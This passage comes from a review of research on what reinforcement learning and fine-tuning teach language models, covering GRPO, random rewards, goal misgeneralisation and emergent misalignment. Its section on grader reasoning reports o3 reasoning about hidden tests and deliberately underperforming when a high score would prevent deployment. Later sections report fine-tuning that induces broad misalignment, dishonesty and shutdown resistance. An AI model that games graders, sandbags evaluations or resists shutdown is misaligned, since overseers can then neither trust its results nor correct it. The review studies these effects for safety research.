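Fine-tuning on successes and GRPO differ less than this example suggests. The illegal step appears in seven of the 16 attempts, or 44%, but in only 25% of the successes, so imitating the successes would also make it rarer. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited attempts and very small updates, fine-tuning on successes pushes the model in the same direction as maximising the reward. The methods differ when samples are small, and the experiments used only four attempts per problem. If the only success among four attempts contains an illegal step, fine-tuning trains the model to copy that step, regardless of how many failures also contain it. If two of the three failures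 contain it, GRPO still pushes the model towards the step, but only a third as strongly as if none did.

The formula also leaves out parts of the algorithm, including the limit on how far each update can change a token's probability. It makes the results plausible but doesn't prove that the mechanism it describes produced them. It does imply that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so the model must have begun learning to merge on problems it could already sometimes solve.

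### Merged steps in Boolean circuits

In the rewriting experiment, each merge is a fixed string of letters, so the model might have memorised the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, had to simplify logical circuits. One circuit computes A XOR (B XOR B). A step-by-step solution first replaces B XOR B with 0 and then A XOR 0 with A, while a merged step replaces the whole expression with A.

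The researchers gave the logical operations meaningless names, so that the model could not easily use what it knew about them, and fine-tuned it on examples that removed one gate at a time. The model then solved 39 of 40 circuits that could be solved this way within the 128-token limit, but it rarely solved circuits that needed merged steps, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. All of these solutions used a valid merged step, and none contained an invalid one.

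In one respect, this is stronger evidence than the rewriting results. The starting model was already good at circuits that needed no merging, so a lack of direction can't explain its failures on circuits that did.

The merged steps also carried over to circuits with different variable names. The model correctly applied the two types of merge required in training in all 42 test circuits where they were relevant. It also simplified "X OR (Y XOR Y)" to X in seven of nine cases, although training never required this, but it did not simplify "(X AND Y) OR X" to X in any of 11 cases. The three merges it learned all remove an expression with a constant value, while the one it missed does not. The model had therefore learned something more general than individual strings but much narrower than Boolean algebra.

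### Problems already within the base model's reach

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies existing strategies rather than building new ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 school-level word problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once.

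These problems were not very hard for the base model. A problem counted as wrong if the model failed it in a single attempt, always choosing the most likely next token. With random sampling, the base model was right on 23.5% of attempts. The result shows that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more reliable on these problems, but it provides little evidence about problems that the base model fails a thousand times in a row.

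Du and colleagues also found that much of the early improvement in a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was in how it presented its answers. The reward required a correct number inside a particular tag or box. A short training run raised the share of responses using the tag or box from 9% to 53%, while accuracy with or without it rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding a few internal directions associated with formatting to the model before this training had much the same effect. In a longer run of 2,000 steps, accuracy with or without the tag or box rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the model's mathematics.

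How much a prompt can achieve without training depends on the test. In another of their comparisons, showing a base model a few solved examples raised its accuracy on the word problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, the examples raised its accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, well below the 61.4% it reached through reinforcement learning.

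### Choosing between known strategies

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a more useful form of amplification, in which the model learns which strategy suits which problem. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do modular arithmetic with symbols in place of numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards or backwards through the operations can solve either type, but each strategy is much easier on one of them.

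They fine-tuned some copies of the model on forward solutions only, some on backward solutions only, and some on a random mix. All three kinds scored about 80% on problems with two to five operations. After GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, the forward-only copies levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%, while the copies trained on both reached at least 95%. These mixed copies had mostly learned to use the forward strategy on one type of problem and the backward strategy on the other.

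This also shows that a strategy can become more common without the model preferring it in general. When 90% of the training problems suited the forward strategy, the model used it about 90% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may have grown more common in reasoning models for a similar reason. They saw existing strategies improve on harder problems but saw no new ones appear.

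Reinforcement learning can also change choices much smaller than whole strategies. Zhang and colleagues had the base model write solutions to the AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. The substitutes made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in single-attempt accuracy. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%.

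Copying the trained model's visible habits was not enough, however. It wrote "Wait" about 19 times as often as the base model, but inserting the word by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. Making the base model favour its own most likely solutions more strongly also gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Few tokens need to change, but a trained model had to examine every step to choose them. The small percentage therefore doesn't mean that the base model already had the necessary ability.

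Zhang and colleagues also found a problem with judging the trained model by its success over many attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination of the two models solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Reinforcement learning had made the trained model's solutions less varied, and this can hide useful changes when the number of attempts is large. (The combination's lead over the base model was similar in size but could be due to chance.)

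### One change, two descriptions

Some of the disagreement comes from whether researchers count merged steps or solved problems. Suppose a problem needs three merged steps and the base model has a 5% chance of making each one when the opportunity arises. It then solves the problem about once in 8,000 attempts, and has an 88% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. If training raises each probability to 80%, the model succeeds on about half of its attempts. Both descriptions of this change are correct: training made an existing habit 16 times as common, measured by merged steps, and it created an ability, measured by solved problems.

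The studies also differed in how much a new strategy could help. In the arithmetic experiment, choosing well between two known strategies was enough to reach 95%, so a third could have added little. In the rewriting and circuit experiments, no step-by-step solution to the harder problems fit within the token limit. Training time may matter too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, while merged steps in the rewriting experiment started to spread only around iteration 5,000. However, the two models are too different for a direct comparison.

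The results would therefore fit together if outcome rewards build new combinations mainly when existing strategies can't earn the reward and the base model occasionally produces the pieces. One could test this by training copies of the same base model with different token limits. Merged steps should then spread much less when the limit leaves room for single ones. It would also help to calculate the probability that the base model gives to a specific merged solution, which can reveal chances far too small to show up in 1,024 attempts. (A later section covers what researchers have proved about when outcome rewards can produce such combinations.)

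### Random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly when trained with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the AIME problems from 2025, which are newer than the model. The survey describes three competing explanations.

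*Clipping* limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards might therefore strengthen habits that are already common, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence against this explanation. In its runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without it.

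Another explanation is *contamination*: the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that training with random or wrong rewards makes the model recall memorised answers. During a run that rewarded wrong answers, the Qwen model assigned increasing probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but decreasing probability to the full text of problem and answer together. Llama and OLMo models did not show this pattern. Yan and colleagues traced the recall to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons there.

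Even this model improved slightly on a set of problems that had not leaked, so recall doesn't account for all of its gains. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the training improved its formatting and drew out abilities it already had.

The remaining explanation is *model strength*. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because there are fewer wrong answers to reward by accident. If c of 16 attempts are correct, true rewards give the correct ones a total of c(16−c)/16 above the average reward. Random rewards lose this same amount on average, which is 4 with eight correct attempts and 1.75 with 14.

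But the average loss equals the whole push that true rewards would have given, so the correct attempts get no net push. This helps explain why a strong model might not get worse, but not why it should improve. Chen and colleagues saw gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. One Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although that run later became unstable. They note that the model's base model and its teacher both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so recall could still have contributed.

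### Random rewards on generated problems

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested these explanations on versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. It used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. For the version saved at the end of pretraining, true rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. For a version saved slightly later, after the developers had switched to more carefully chosen and task-focused data, random rewards alone raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

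To test whether the quality of the attempts explained this difference, the researchers trained both versions on the same attempts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. The later version still gained more. When both trained on the later version's attempts, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. The gains must therefore depend on something about the model itself, as well as on how many correct answers happen to be rewarded. The comparison using the earlier version's attempts is much weaker evidence, because about 4.2 points of the later version's 4.5-point average gain came from a single run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

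In one experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and give the answer in a set format, but replaced the question with random tokens. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can't practise arithmetic on a meaningless question, so in the successful runs it must have made better use of something it could already do. They acknowledge that this could be as superficial as a more reliable way of producing answers.

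These gains are also erratic. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four contributed little or nothing. Across 12 saved versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. Random rewards seem to push a model in an arbitrary direction, and for some models, in their current state, many directions improve how they use what they know.

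A large improvement after reinforcement learning does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the rewards. A run with random rewards can serve as a control. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, the gap between 79.5 and 4.3 points shows that information about correct answers was essential, but it does not show whether the model used that information to build a new strategy or to select an old one.

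### Reasoning about the grader

Some strategies that grow during reinforcement learning involve reasoning about how the answer will be judged. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined this in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. In one test, the model considered whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its code.

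The researchers studied a part of o3's capabilities training that came before any safety training. Over this period, the share of responses to safety tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no safety tests. On capability tests this share stayed at zero, but metagaming, a broader category, increased on both kinds of test. OpenAI's more recent training runs have shown similar increases.

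In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth. In another test, reasoning about evaluation increased over training when the model was told in the prompt that a high score would prevent its deployment, but not when it was told that a low score would.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that intensive reinforcement learning may tend to select for this kind of reasoning because it is broadly useful for earning rewards. This is plausible, since working out what a grader checks can help on many tasks. By the logic of the GRPO formula, though, a habit can spread just by being more common among successful attempts, whether or not it caused the success. The study has no comparison run that would separate these possibilities. It also doesn't show whether training created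 the habit, and the 2% at the start suggests that at least one form of it was already there.

Metagaming grew without a general turn towards bad behaviour. In a test that invites the model to misreport its answers to a safety board, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but did not change significantly overall. Successful cheating on the training tasks was very rare throughout. The study also found none of the villainous reasoning that some other training experiments have produced.

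The measurements cover only what the model wrote down, as judged mostly by another language model, and the wording made this difficult. The model increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and the researchers discovered this only through extensive reading. It also mixed up "training" and "evaluation" so freely that they often could not say which one it took itself to be in. (A later section covers attempts to measure directly whether a model is seeking reward.)

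Safety training had mixed effects. Between the end of capabilities training and release, metagaming fell from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task. In the test where a high score would prevent deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well in the log test for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

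## Goals and traits that spread beyond the training tasks

Training doesn't always determine what goal a model pursues or how it reasons. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, an agent earns the same reward with either goal and may learn either one. Similarly, fine-tuning examples on one narrow subject don't specify how a language model should behave on other subjects, but they can still change its behaviour there.

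### Running past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

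This is goal misgeneralisation, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define by three conditions. In the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, its behaviour does not amount to doing that task, and its behaviour does amount to doing some other task. They count a model as capable if a little fine-tuning or a different prompt would get it to do the task well. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the network need not represent a goal internally. (A later section covers how far behaviour can reveal a goal.)

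Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could succeed by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully, collecting one penalty after another even though it could observe its own rewards, and scored far worse than the agent that got stuck.

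A badly written reward is a separate problem. The simple checker in the train puzzles gave full marks to lists of eastbound trains, which its designers didn't want. CoinRun's reward didn't have this flaw, because an agent that missed the coin earned nothing.

The training data may even contain the information needed to tell the two goals apart. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no points. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. In training it had earned points for eating apples and never for collecting shields, but preferring shields had worked well enough. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

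Language models can do something similar without further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first".

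### What maze agents prefer

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training history can predict what it will pursue in new situations. They trained 108 agents to find an object in small random mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, such as finding a red cross, and the other 96 learned a second goal after the first. Each maze contained only one object, so an agent trained to find a red cross could earn full reward by going to red things, to crosses or to any object.

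The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 276 different pairs, including objects with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on, and ran each pair 100 times. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

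Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The reward did not require consistent choices between two objects from agents that had only ever seen one at a time.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

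Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a model that has ten variables, one for each colour and shape in the study, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. The value of an object depends on the variables for its features. Training on a goal raises the goal's value to a fixed target, 1/τ, by the smallest possible change to the variables w:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ·Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

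Here φ lists the goal's features, and the matrix S describes how strongly agents learn each feature and how training on one feature affects the others. The expression φ·Sw_old is the goal's value before training, so training changes little when the goal is already valuable.

For example, suppose all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, every variable starts at zero, and the target is 2. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If an agent has first trained on a red diamond, red starts at 1, so a red cross is already worth 1. Training on the red cross then adds the remaining 1, split equally between red and cross.

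| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, an early goal persists because learning about red crosses doesn't change the values of blue and diamond. In the third row, a shared feature grows stronger and limits the growth of a new one. The last two rows together show that order matters when the goals share a feature.

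Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 settings, mostly the entries of S, to all the agents at once. The fitted model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut choices, or 79.0% on a measure that excludes episodes where the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the most recent goal scored 77.3% and 71.7% on the same two measures. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so order has less influence overall than the example might suggest. In a harder test, the full model was fitted only to agents with one goal, and it predicted the choices of agents with two goals far better than uniform guessing.

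All the agents used the same network design and training algorithm, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complex goals.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training doesn't protect against goal misgeneralisation if such levels are too rare, but that training with a minimax regret objective does.

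The setup has a true goal, such as reaching the cheese in a maze, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. In most training levels, the best way to pursue the proxy is also the best way to pursue the true goal. In a share α of training levels, called telling levels here, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal. After training, the share of telling levels rises to β. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training finds a policy within ε of the best value of its objective.

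The usual objective is the average score over the training levels. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, some policy keeps its average training loss within the allowed ε but pursues the proxy perfectly after training and then loses more than βC on average. The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy. It loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on telling levels, so its average training loss is at most α, which is at most ε.

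The alternative objective uses regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score on the same levels. An adversary picks the mix of levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and training minimises this worst case. The agent can see which level it is in, so one policy could in principle play every level perfectly, which makes the minimum zero. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on whatever mix of levels it meets after training, since its regret on any mix can't exceed its worst case.

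Suppose that 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, that an agent has a regret of 0.8 when it ignores the cheese in those mazes, and that an agent counts as well trained if its average regret is at most ε = 0.02. An agent that always runs to the corner has an average regret of only 0.008, so it counts as well trained. If every later maze has the cheese elsewhere, its average regret rises to 0.8. An adversary would choose those mazes during training, and the agent would not count as well trained because its regret would be far above 0.02.

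The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The developers must be able to train on telling levels, even if they can't identify them in advance, and the reward must be correct on those levels. The levels the agent meets later must also come from the set available to the adversary. Coming within ε in the worst case is much harder than coming within ε on average, and the theorem doesn't show that training will achieve this. The first theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it shows that a bad policy can pass, but not that training will find one.

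Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in simple grid mazes. With ordinary training, the agent kept running to the corner unless about 10% or more of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Methods that store high-regret mazes and train on them succeeded when 1% did. The most advanced method also edited mazes, and the researchers gave it the exact best score for each one. This method worked well at every nonzero share they tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

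In practice, developers seldom know the best possible score and have to estimate it from the agent's past attempts. With these estimates, the methods failed when telling levels were very rare. One method did worse than ordinary training in a harder game with keys and chests. The agent seldom got high scores on that game's telling levels by chance, so the estimates were too low to show how badly it was doing.

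### Bird names and the nineteenth century

Fine-tuning a language model can change its behaviour on subjects that have no obvious connection to the training data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 requests to name a bird species, each answered with a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

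Other training data had similar effects. A model trained to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked about food, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result in Bayesian terms:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

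A persona here is a set of characters and behaviours, such as those of nineteenth-century speakers. A modern assistant would almost never give 208 outdated bird names in a row, so the data strongly favour a nineteenth-century persona over a modern one. However, the data fit equally well with a persona that is nineteenth-century about birds and modern about everything else, and only the prior, P(persona), can distinguish between these two. The researchers suggest that the prior favours the broader persona because GPT-4.1's pretraining included many speakers from that century and none who switched periods when discussing birds.

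This is the same problem as the spam filter's, with the prior serving as the inductive bias. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that they explained the result after seeing it, which is much easier than predicting it.

The random seed used in training can also affect how far a learned behavior generalizes. In another experiment, a model was trained to act as the nth US president when given a string of digits with the number n at a fixed position. In some training runs, the model learned to do this with perfect accuracy for presidents left out of the training data, while in others its accuracy on them stayed at chance. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and their progress on the training data looked much the same.

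### Broad misalignment from insecure code

Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and other colleagues had reported a more alarming case, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to code, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

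The model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such rates also depend on the model used as a judge and its scoring thresholds, and that a loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment. When they measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, models with similar overall rates misbehaved in very different ways.

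### A persona or ordinary similarity

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads so widely. Some think bad answers are evidence about the kind of speaker who would write them, so fine-tuning shifts the model towards that persona, which affects its answers on every subject. Others think fine-tuning changes how the model responds to the training prompts, and that this change carries over to other prompts to the extent that the model represents them similarly.

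Nadaf offers some of the most direct evidence for a persona. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's internal activity should reflect who it takes the speaker to be. The directions of these differences overlapped across four unrelated subjects, scoring 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 expected by chance.

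Removing the persona directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more misalignment than the data's variety could explain. The persona account predicts this, because a speaker who gives bad advice on several subjects is more likely to be a bad character than one who is wrong only about medicine.

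However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The experiment may therefore show only that a model doesn't generalise a behaviour it hasn't learned. The contrast with educational code also did not reappear in this model's answers. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and versions trained on the educational framing did so 4.5–8.0% of the time.

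In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) could also increase or decrease misalignment in four other models by adjusting single persona-related features. They then fine-tuned models on human-written texts associated with those features. These texts didn't reliably cause misalignment, but artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did, so having a persona in the training text is evidently not enough on its own.

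The main evidence for similarity comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts and its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. This correlation is less precise than it sounds, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result.

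Misalignment was about half as common when the same content appeared as code to complete instead of as advice. The directions associated with misalignment also differed between data sets. Removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. This result is inconsistent with all such models sharing a single evil persona.

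Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they had instructed to be evil. The correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged only −0.08 for the instructed models, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models. They take this as evidence against the persona account. But the correlations for the instructed models ranged from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo, and in Olmo the instructed and fine-tuned models had nearly the same correlation.

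In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship for individual questions. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in how harmless or aligned its answers were afterwards.

The two accounts are compatible. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona that was already in the model, and similarity to the training prompts could determine when that persona appears. This would explain why Nadaf can suppress misalignment by removing persona directions and why Li and colleagues can predict which prompts bring it out. The similarity account has done better at prediction so far, but it predicts where a model will misbehave more than what the misbehaviour will be. For example, knowing how similar a prompt is to a list of bird names isn't enough to predict that the model will say the US has 38 states.

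### Predicting which traits will spill over

Hunter and colleagues tested prediction more broadly. Using three models, they compared several ways of predicting how fine-tuning on demonstrations of one of 24 traits would change the other traits, an effect they call spillover. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a prediction put all the changes in the right order.

| Basis for predicting spillover from fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
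|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |
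| The effect in the opposite direction (from B to A instead of A to B) | 0.18 |

The best way to predict the effects of fine-tuning is to run the same fine-tuning on another model. This requires no theory of generalisation, but it is of limited use to a developer who wants a warning before training anything. System prompts require no training, but their predictions were no more accurate than the average effect of training on other traits, a forecast that barely depends on which trait the demonstrations target.

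Hunter and colleagues call this average effect drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift was mostly toward the model's own base model, with a correlation of 0.88. Much of what looks like one trait spreading to another may therefore come from fine-tuning weakening the character that earlier training gave the model, rather than from a psychological link between the two traits.

Spillover also depended on the training method. Spillover from GRPO, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward, correlated at only 0.42 with spillover from training on demonstrations. If the target trait alone determined which persona a model adopts, the two methods should have had more similar effects. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model, Anthropic's account in which training after pretraining selects among personas, is "directionally correct" but far from complete. They ran each experiment only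 once, and their demonstrations inevitably showed traits besides the intended one, so some of the spillover may reflect traits already in the training data.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used an automated search to find 6,575 small data sets that look like ordinary training data but induce behaviours such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64, machine-learning researchers correctly identified an induced behaviour in 63% of trials and a frontier language model did so in 86%, where guessing would give 50%. These results are consistent with Claude Opus 5.5's weak forecasts, because picking a behaviour from a short list is much easier than ranking hundreds of possible changes.

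The problem also occurs outside experiments. Ye and colleagues cite the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained on a data set of business skills that turned out to make the model more dishonest.

### How far the likeness to reasoning heuristics goes

The agent that runs right resembles a model that relies on word overlap. In both cases, two rules fit the training data, the model learns the unintended one, and diagnostic inputs expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note the resemblance to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is in the goal instead of the behaviour. Early goals also persisted in Brown and Young's mazes, much as a crude early heuristic seemed to survive later training in the bracket networks.

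A model that misuses word overlap gets an answer wrong, but an agent with the wrong goal uses all its skill to pursue that goal, so greater ability can make the result worse. For this reason, Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of competence.

Traits are further removed from reasoning heuristics. In the rewriting experiment, merging steps helped the model earn its reward, even though nobody had asked for it. By contrast, no bird-name example rewarded or penalised the model's answer about the number of states. Reasoning about graders may fall between these cases, since it could help the model earn rewards but also spread to tests outside the training.

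The remedies also differ. A developer who suspects that an agent has learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin can move the coin in some training levels. For unwanted traits, one remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Betley and colleagues expect this to work on their data sets, but the developer has to know which behaviour to ask for, and that is hard to tell from a list of old bird names.

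## How such strategies are detected

A model's answers on familiar inputs seldom reveal the strategy behind them. Researchers use different methods depending on whether they want to know which rule a model follows, what it assumes when it has few examples, which description of its workings fits best, or why it acts as it does.

### Which rule does the model follow?

Most of the evidence so far comes from diagnostic inputs, such as the HANS sentence pairs that contradict the word-overlap heuristic. To build a diagnostic set, researchers name at least two rules that fit the training data, find inputs on which the rules give different answers, and keep those inputs out of training. The inputs should otherwise resemble the training data as closely as possible, because a model may fail on an unusual input for reasons unrelated to its rule. Shah and colleagues' misleading partner was a good test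 of their agent's goal because, unlike the upside-down view, it did not impair the agent's skills.

Researchers also have to decide whether to remove a cue or reverse it. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two models of about a billion parameters to classify sentences as positive or negative. In 99% of the training examples, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The Llama model was almost always right when this cue was present. Without the cue, it scored 49.0%, about chance, while a version trained on ordinary text scored 93.2%. The Gemma model scored 60.2% without the cue.

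Removing the cue shows what else a model has learned. Reversing it would show whether the model follows the cue or the meaning when the two conflict. For example, if capitals had marked negative sentences, the test would put positive sentences in capitals. A model might be able to judge meaning well and still rely on capitals whenever they are present.

Testing one trained network is rarely enough to find out which rules a training method produces, because networks trained in much the same way can learn different rules, as the bracket networks did. If a share q of training runs learns some rule, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − q)^n. For a rule that one run in ten learns, five runs all miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Pretraining a large commercial model 29 times is too expensive, so tests of such a model may not show what its training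 recipe usually produces.

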